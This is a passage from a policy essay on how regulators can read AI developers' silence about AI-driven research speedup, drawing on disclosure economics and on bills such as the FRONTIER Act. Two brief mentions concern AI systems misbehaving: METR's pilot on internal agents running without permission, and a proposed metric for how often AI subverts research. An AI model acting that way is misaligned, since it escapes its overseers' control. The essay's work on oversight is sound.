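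The first reason is a disclosure cost in Verrecchia's sense, since the developer bears it, while the second concerns harm to everyone else. If the second reason is correct, a regulator that wants slower progress should not want the details published either. But because both reasons are about publication, neither is much of an argument against showing the evidence to a government that can keep it secret. thezvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions, supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

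We also have only Anthropic's word for how useful the redacted details would be to a rival. METR had read them and could have made at least a rough judgment of its own, but it quoted Anthropic's explanation of the redactions without endorsing it.

McCandlish also promised that, within weeks, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, its position on the threshold and new measures for safety and security. Anthropic gave its position first, saying in its share-sale filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive announced some new measures. Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody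 outside the company can confirm the delay, because they never saw the original start date.

An analysis of pace from Anthropic would help outsiders most if it included some of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. The index's growth is already public, and more detail about it would not help them judge how much of that growth AI caused. Delays like the one in November will also complicate later comparisons. If Anthropic trains fewer models in a half-year because it chose to wait, its index will grow more slowly, even if AI is helping its researchers as much as ever. A regulator that saw only the slower growth could wrongly conclude that the acceleration had ended.

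### Cotra's reading of the threshold

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July. As she describes it, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to computing power or other inputs. She thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

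METR's central estimate of 1.9x is slightly below a doubling, but under the policy as Cotra describes it, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible explanation for it. The September system card set a stricter threshold, a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and the AI-attributable speedup of about 1.6x is well below that. So someone could accept all of METR's figures and conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy but not the one in its system card.

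Cotra also tried to explain how a company could be progressing only twice as fast when its researchers felt 12 times as productive. In her account, progress comes from training compute and from better methods, which get more out of each chip. Training compute has not accelerated, so better methods must account for the whole speedup. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

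Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the kind of formula applied earlier to OpenAI's survey, labour must rise by the square of the gain in methods, or four- to ninefold. Cotra then raises this estimate to about 10x, with wide uncertainty, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She finds it striking that this is close to the 12x that staff reported.

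We can also run the calculation in reverse. If labour is 12 times as productive, methods should improve about 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress should be between 2.2x and 2.6x before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. This is compatible with METR's estimate, but the calculation mainly shows that the two figures do not contradict each other. Each step involves a guess, and the answer changes a lot if labour matters more than experiments. If labour had twice the weight of computing power, a threefold gain in methods would need about five times the labour instead of nine. The staff polls are also too weak to confirm anything.

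### Which explanation fits Anthropic's silence

In his survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) found no unifying theory of disclosure, only many stylised models that each examine a small part of it. Explaining Anthropic's conduct in 2026 seems to require more than one of these models.

Dye's model fits this case worst, because after METR described the data it saw, Anthropic could not plausibly claim to have no evidence about its speedup. It could still claim to be unsure what the evidence meant, and METR's researchers were also unsure.

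Anthropic also does not look like a developer that hides a high speedup to avoid regulation, at least in November. It invited METR in and let METR publish an estimate higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's own latest system card. Anthropic does not deserve too much credit for candour, because it was about to sell shares and was calling for the whole industry to slow down, which gave it reasons to want a high figure known. The August report fits the hiding explanation better, because its wording concealed a doubt that was awkward for Anthropic and of little use to anyone else.

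Verrecchia's model fits the redactions best. Anthropic let METR publish the pace of its progress but removed most of the evidence on what was causing it, which is what a competitor would most want to know. But a regulator needs the same evidence to judge whether the acceleration will continue. A developer that wanted to hide from a regulator how far the acceleration might go would redact mostly the same pages and give the same reason. The public can't distinguish these two motives, and METR, which might have been able to, did not say which it thought more likely.

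The arrangement weakens other developers' use of trade secrets as an excuse for silence. Anthropic has shown that a company can let an outsider report its overall pace while keeping most of its methods secret. If a rival now cites trade secrets to avoid giving any figure, a regulator can reply that they justify redacting the evidence but not the number. In the example, lowering the disclosure cost from 0.5x to 0.05x raises the cutoff from 2x to 2.9x and the estimate for a silent developer from 2.5x to 2.95x.

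A real regulator shouldn't go that far, because the review took a lot of time from two of Anthropic's most knowledgeable researchers, and a smaller developer might not have such people to spare. Outsiders who hold a company's secrets can also lose them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer deciding whether to open its records to METR would have to consider the risk.

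## Rules that would make silence informative

A regulator with legal powers can make silence less ambiguous, for example by requiring developers to measure their speedup or by punishing those that falsely claim to have no figure. Such rules would have filled a gap in October 2026, when Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies had automated or how much computing power went to experiments that AI directed.

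### A duty to measure

Developers cannot claim ignorance of their AI-attributable speedup if the law requires them to measure it. In Dye's model, this duty raises *p*, the probability that a developer knows its speedup. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of silent developers that are hiding a figure would rise from 29% to 78%, so silence would be much stronger evidence of a hidden figure. But the share of all developers that hide a figure would fall only from 21% to 17%, because many more would know their speedup.

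The duty ensures that a figure exists, but the figure may be unreliable. A developer that fears the result can comply by asking a handful of staff a vague question. Suppose every developer complies, but each figure is accurate only half the time and is otherwise random. A regulator can then infer from silence that the figure is 3x, as in the unraveling argument, but a figure of 3x justifies an estimate of only 2.5x.

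A duty only to hand over existing figures can backfire. Matthews and Postlewaite found that sellers who must disclose any test result may prefer not to test. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a U.S. House bill from August 2026, has this weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests advanced AI models before release under agreements with their developers. The bill would require each agreement to oblige the developer to answer requests about how far it used AI to build the model. CAISI could ask for any metric "maintained by such developer in the ordinary course of business", an estimate of how much of that use had no human review, and the method behind the estimate.

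A developer that dislikes such requests can stop maintaining the metric. It could hardly stop recording how much computing power its agents use, but it could easily cancel a staff survey or stop estimating its AI-attributable speedup. The bill would therefore most discourage the measurements that come closest to speedup. Requiring every developer to produce a short list of figures would remove this incentive.

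### A signed statement that no figure exists

In Dye's model, a developer without a figure cannot prove that it has none. A regulator could let such a developer sign a statement that it has no figure, and penalize false statements. If nobody lied, the developers without a figure would sign, and any developer that neither signed nor published would be withholding a figure.

Suppose again that speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x, three-quarters of developers have a figure, and all of them want a low estimate. Honest signers average 2x, so a developer at 3x could lower the regulator's estimate of its speedup from 3x to 2x by signing falsely. To deter every lie, the expected penalty must be as bad for the developer as a 1x increase in the regulator's estimate. If the regulator catches one lie in ten, the actual penalty must be ten times as bad.

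A weaker penalty still helps. If the expected penalty is worth 0.5x, developers with figures above 2.74x sign the statement falsely, and 28% of signers are hiding a figure, compared with 50% of silent developers without the statement. With this penalty, the regulator estimates a signer's speedup at 2.24x.

Penalties that sound large may be too small to deter the biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter to September. A penalty on the executive who signed might deter more.

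The statement also depends on what counts as a figure. A developer with complete logs but no agreed way to interpret them could honestly sign a statement that it doesn't know its speedup. The regulator could avoid this by listing records and studies, such as staff surveys, task success rates and controlled trials, and asking the developer which it has. The answers would also show how many indicators the developer had to choose from when it published one. Outsiders need that number to correct for selective disclosure.

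Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections centre on illegal conduct, and no law currently makes it illegal to keep quiet about a high speedup. If false statements were an offence, an employee who knew that a developer had hidden a survey would have something illegal to report, which would make detection more likely.

### Why some penalties reduce disclosure

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that penalties for withholding information don't always increase disclosure. A seller in his model has a duty to disclose any estimate he holds of an asset's value, but does so only when it benefits him. After the sale, an investigator may discover a withheld estimate, in which case the seller pays damages in proportion to the amount the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages make the seller disclose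 less often.

Suppose assets are worth anything from nothing to $100, and three-quarters of sellers know the value of theirs. Without damages, buyers pay $33 for an asset whose seller is silent, and informed sellers withhold any value below that. Now suppose the expected damages are half of the overpayment. A seller with a $30 asset who keeps quiet gains $3 and expects to pay back $1.50, so he still keeps quiet. Buyers also expect some compensation, so they pay more when a seller is silent. That price rises to $39, and the share of informed sellers who withhold rises from 33% to 39%.

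A fine paid to the government would compensate no one, so it would not raise the reward for silence in this way. But a proportional fine would still have no effect unless the expected fine exceeded the gain from hiding, because a developer that gained little would also expect to pay little. A flat penalty, like the one for a false statement, works better because it can outweigh a small gain even when the chance of detection is low. Dye's full result is more relevant to developers that hide a low speedup from investors, because investors who win a lawsuit receive damages.

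### A presumption that silence means a high speedup

A regulator could also announce in advance that it will treat every silent developer as if its speedup were 3x. This would make Milgrom's extreme scepticism a written rule, applied even though some developers have no figure. Developers with a figure would then publish it, but the regulator would assume 3x for the quarter of developers without one, whose average is 2x.

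Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, compared a decision-maker who commits to a policy before seeing the evidence with one who makes the best judgement afterwards. They found that, under natural conditions, the outcome is the same, so the decision-maker gains nothing from being able to commit.

The example shows why. Measure the regulator's inaccuracy by squaring the gap between its estimate and the truth, and averaging over all developers.

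| Estimate for silent developers | Share of developers silent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33x (no commitment) | 50% | 0.15 |
| 2.5x | 44% | 0.16 |
| 3x | 25% | 0.33 |

No other estimate does better than 2.33x. A slightly harsher one leads a few more developers to publish, but their speedups are just above 2.33x, so the regulator was already almost right about them. The harsher estimate is also less accurate for the developers that stay silent. A regulator that considers underestimates worse than overestimates would choose a higher estimate, but it would choose the same one with or without the power to commit.

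This result assumes that the regulator reasons well and that developers' evidence is fixed, and a presumption may help when either assumption fails. The participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting, and a written rule could prevent an agency from making the same mistake. A presumption also gives developers a stronger reason to measure their speedup. If the regulator estimates 2.33x for a developer that publishes no figure, the developer can expect to lower that estimate by 0.44x if it measures its speedup and publishes the result only when it is favourable. If the regulator presumes 3x, the expected reduction is 1x, so a more expensive study becomes worthwhile.

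The presumption would be hard to maintain, though. If it worked, every developer with a figure would publish it, and the regulator would know that it was applying the 3x estimate only to companies that had no figure. Officials would be tempted to make exceptions, and developers that expected exceptions would go back to withholding their figures. A developer that wanted to look fast could also get an official estimate of 3x by saying nothing. I think a presumption makes more sense for figures that any large developer can easily produce, with the signed statement available to those that have none.

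### Fixed definitions, confidential reports and marked omissions

If developers can choose a definition after seeing the results, most will be able to find one that suits them. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the metric, the reference period and the reporting date in advance. Chan and colleagues propose metrics it could use, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert the research, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. They want companies and outside organisations to start tracking these metrics, with government support.

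These metrics would measure changes in how research is done more directly than its pace. The capital share, for example, could rise because AI was replacing researchers or because chips had become more expensive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and notes that the companies publishing similar figures, Anthropic among them, have proposed no thresholds for triggering limits. Unless high figures have consequences, developers have nothing to gain from proving that their speedup is low, so a regulator can infer little from their silence. A single threshold would give a developer safely below it no reason to publish an even lower estimate. Requirements that tighten gradually as estimated speedup rises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety research, would give every developer a reason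 to publish.

Confidential reporting addresses developers' concerns about disclosing information to investors and rivals. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, in which developers give detailed and sensitive information to the government and more general reports to the public. This depends on the government keeping the sensitive information secret, which becomes harder with each additional recipient. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports.

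Suppose publication would cost a developer 0.5x, and each office that receives its report has a 2% chance of leaking it. With one recipient, the expected cost is 0.01x, and by the formula for disclosure costs, developers with speedups up to 2.98x would report voluntarily. With 21 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 35%, the expected cost is 0.17x, and the cutoff falls to 2.65x. If the law compels the report, the developer cannot respond to the leak risk by staying silent, but it can write down as little as possible.

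A rule on *marked omissions* would let developers withhold information as long as they disclosed that they had done so. A developer that marked its speedup estimate as withheld would be admitting that it had one, so the regulator could distinguish it from developers that never made an estimate. The developer could still claim to be protecting a trade secret, and the regulator still wouldn't know how much disclosing the estimate would harm the developer.

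A rule that requires developers to mark gaps in their disclosures fails if someone can choose which gaps to mark, or if developers mark so many trivial gaps that nobody can find the important ones. A regulator could ask developers to mark a gap only where a required figure is missing, give one of a few standard reasons, and send its staff an unredacted copy.

### When outsiders produce their own estimate

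A regulator could commission its own estimate of each developer's speedup, perhaps from public tests of the developer's models. Acharya and colleagues found that outside news can prompt disclosure from a previously silent firm. Quigley and Walther (2017) show in *Inside and outside information* that the prospect of outside news can also lead a firm to stay silent.

Quigley and Walther consider stress tests, in which a financial regulator publishes its assessment of how well banks would survive a crisis. In their example, investors will withdraw their money from a bank unless they become more optimistic about it. Without a stress test, every sound bank proves its soundness. But if an accurate test is coming, the very best banks are confident of passing and don't bother to prove theirs. Silence then becomes less suspicious, so slightly weaker banks can also stay silent, and so on. Quigley and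 Walther call this *reverse unraveling*.

The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose the regulator restricts any developer whose speedup it estimates at 1.8x or more. Every developer has a figure for its own speedup, and publishing it is a tenth as burdensome as being restricted. The average speedup is 2x, so a regulator with no outside estimate would restrict any developer that stayed silent. Every developer below 1.8x therefore publishes. These developers make up 40% of the total, and the regulator restricts only the other 60%, which are all at 1.8x or more.

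Now suppose an outside body will release an estimate of each developer's speedup after the developers have decided whether to publish. Each estimate is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 0.3x in either direction. A developer at 1.1x will receive an estimate of at most 1.4x, which is impossible for a developer at 1.8x or above, so it can stay silent without being mistaken for one. Once the slowest developers are silent, the regulator can no longer be sure that a silent developer with an outside estimate of 1.55x is above 1.8x, so somewhat faster developers can risk silence too.

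The process stops at 1.47x, and only 17% of developers still publish. The regulator now makes mistakes it did not make before the outside estimate existed. For instance, a silent developer at 1.8x escapes restriction about a third of the time. Quigley and Walther prove more generally that better outside information can leave the audience worse informed overall, and that a small improvement in that information can greatly reduce disclosure.

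Quigley and Walther find that better outside information tends to discourage disclosure at the margin when the audience starts out pessimistic and to encourage it when the audience starts out optimistic. A regulator already inclined to restrict every developer therefore has more reason to worry about reverse unraveling than one inclined to leave developers alone.

A developer's silence would also be more informative if it came after the developer had seen an unflattering draft of the regulator's estimate. Quigley and Walther assume that a bank must decide whether to disclose before it knows its test result, and they note that the best banks would have a stronger incentive to disclose if they could respond afterwards. A regulator could send each developer a draft estimate of its speedup and allow, say, 30 days for a reply. If the draft overstated the speedup, the developer could correct it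 with evidence. Some developers would wait for the draft before publishing anything, but this would delay disclosure by only a few weeks.

### Outside evaluators and the silent exit

An evaluator with access to a developer's staff and records can find out whether a figure exists, which reduces doubt about what the developer knows. Before its longer assessment of Anthropic, METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot focused on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without permission, but the companies also provided non-public information about trends in their pace of progress.

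The agreements gave METR more independence than it was used to. Companies decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR also let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. Readers of the report know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth started and withdrew. A company's absence could mean that METR never invited it, that it declined, or that it saw its draft results and left.

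Suppose 150 of 200 developers join an exercise like this one, and the evaluator measures each participant's speedup. If outsiders don't know who joined, participants that look fast can leave and blend in with the 50 that never took part. As in the earlier example from Dye's model, 50 developers leave, and the regulator estimates every absent developer at 2.33x. The evaluator could have named the 150 at the start without revealing any of its findings. The regulator would then have known who had left, and leaving would have been as damaging as silence is in the unraveling argument.

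A list of names might deter companies from joining at all, and METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Those relationships also affected the report. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the lack of criticism of a company is not strong evidence in that company's favour.

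Compulsory participation would prevent developers from withdrawing quietly. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent, government-licensed verifier and give it unredacted access. Verifiers would then no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access, though they might still want its business. If developers can pick their own verifiers, they may prefer lenient ones, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

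### Which laws and bills reach speedup figures

None of the main laws in force requires a developer to report its speedup. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require a public framework for managing risks, including risks from models used only inside the company (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, IFP, August 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI policy well beyond the state. Those choices could make the frameworks more informative, but a framework describes how a company manages risk and need not include a measurement of research pace.

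Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying with the law, and the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This power is close to the signed statement, since a false claim to have no figure would carry a penalty. But the Commission has to connect its question to a duty in the Act, and Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover models used only inside a company if they are used outside the EU. They also found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does little to reveal how far AI research has been automated.

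In the United States, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act comes closest to addressing AI research speedup. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from the congressman's office, says the government has no reliable way to track how fast capabilities inside AI companies are accelerating. But the information the bill would collect is mainly about how much developers use AI in their research, and a high share of use is compatible with almost any speedup. CAISI would also track trends in AI capabilities, which might let it make its own estimate of the pace.

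Participation would remain voluntary, according to a statement by the bill's co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, reported by MeriTalk. The disclosure duty comes with a testing agreement, so a developer can avoid it by declining to sign, and CAISI would then also lose its chance to test the model. The duty covers only the model under evaluation, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relied on models that the company had not released. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists the bill as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

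Two other bills would require developers to file reports, but not on the pace of their research. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when a model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* gives the deadline as seven days after discovery. A developer could meet this requirement by reporting the ability once, without ever saying how much faster its research had become.

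Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more, including how quickly their models are improving, what is driving the improvement, and how far their best internal models are ahead of their public ones. They consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. But they "do not recommend legal mandates" for this information, and would limit compulsory public disclosure to how companies manage risk. Their proposal to place CAISI staff inside AI companies could do more to make silence informative. In Ebert and Schneider's model, developers withhold less when outsiders may discover that a figure exists, and government staff inside a company would have a good chance of finding out.

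| Instrument | Force | Closest it comes to a speedup figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State law | A framework for managing risk |
| EU AI Act | Law | Answers the Commission needs to check compliance |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill, voluntary participation | Existing metrics on the use of AI in research |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, compulsory | Summary of assessed risks from internal use |
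| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, compulsory | Report that a model can accelerate research |
| Metrics from Chan and colleagues | Voluntary | Measures of automation and its effects |
| Recommendations from Fist and colleagues | Voluntary | Rate of progress and its causes |

The US government may not need a new law to demand figures. Fist and colleagues note that in January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to gather information privately about the development of advanced AI. That September it proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but never finalised it. Toner and colleagues mention the same Act as a way to require private disclosure. In November 2026, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urged Congress to create a special committee to deal with the dangers of automated AI research.

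### OpenAI's support for compulsory tracking

OpenAI has asked for more than most of these bills would require. Its June policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that developers share measurements of *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI development that AI itself accelerates, with CAISI. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements. In September OpenAI repeated its support for compulsory public tracking, and in another post it called for mandatory national regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also wanted mandatory safety rules and hoped the industry would slow down.

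A company can reasonably support a duty for all developers to publish figures, even if it would be reluctant to publish its own alone. If only OpenAI reveals what is speeding up its research, its rivals learn from it and it learns nothing in return. A duty that applied to everyone would let OpenAI learn from its rivals too, which would offset some of what it gave away. A developer that is well ahead would still lose from the exchange, because it has less to learn from the others.

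OpenAI may have other motives. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the blueprint as a plan to turn recent state laws into a federal one and then override the states, which would spare OpenAI from following many different state rules. In addition, CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release. OpenAI therefore supports having to disclose its speedup under a system that would not automatically penalize a high one.

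The blueprint leaves important details open. It calls for developers to share "appropriate" measurements, allows redactions in their public reports, and relies on CAISI to develop the methods. Until CAISI does so, a regulator could not assume that a developer was hiding a missing measurement, because nobody would have defined it. Developers could be required to start keeping the underlying records immediately, so that they could calculate the figures later.

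### The case against mandates

One objection to requiring controlled trials is that work is lost when some researchers have to go without agents. A large company could absorb that loss occasionally, but a small one may have too few researchers for a meaningful trial. The requirement should therefore probably apply only to the largest developers.

Leakage is a more serious concern, because a government file on what makes each company's research faster would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. This is mainly a reason not to collect detailed explanations. A regulator could collect speedup figures and a list of the available evidence, then send inspectors to view that evidence at the company without taking copies. It would know less about why research was speeding up, but it would still know which developers had unpublished evidence.

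I think the strongest objection is that nobody yet knows which figures to require. OpenAI calls its own measurement efforts preliminary. Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposed imposing safety and security standards on AI companies at that time because its writer doubted that policymakers could design them well. A metric can also stop being useful soon after a law adopts it. If a rule had required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, Anthropic would already be reporting more than 90%, and that figure could barely rise even if the company's research became several times faster.

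Toner and colleagues report another risk, that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what staff tell officials. The government might then end up with a few outdated metrics in place of frank conversations. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of AI companies' willingness to share information informally. But a company can end informal conversations whenever the news becomes awkward, and an official who stops hearing from it may not know whether it had more to tell.

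These objections are weaker against a rule that developers keep records and sign a list of their existing measurements. Such a rule doesn't require agreement on the best metric, costs little, and reveals few trade secrets. The list could change every year as developers invent new measurements. Developers might still measure less to keep their lists short, so the regulator would need to require at least a few cheap measurements.
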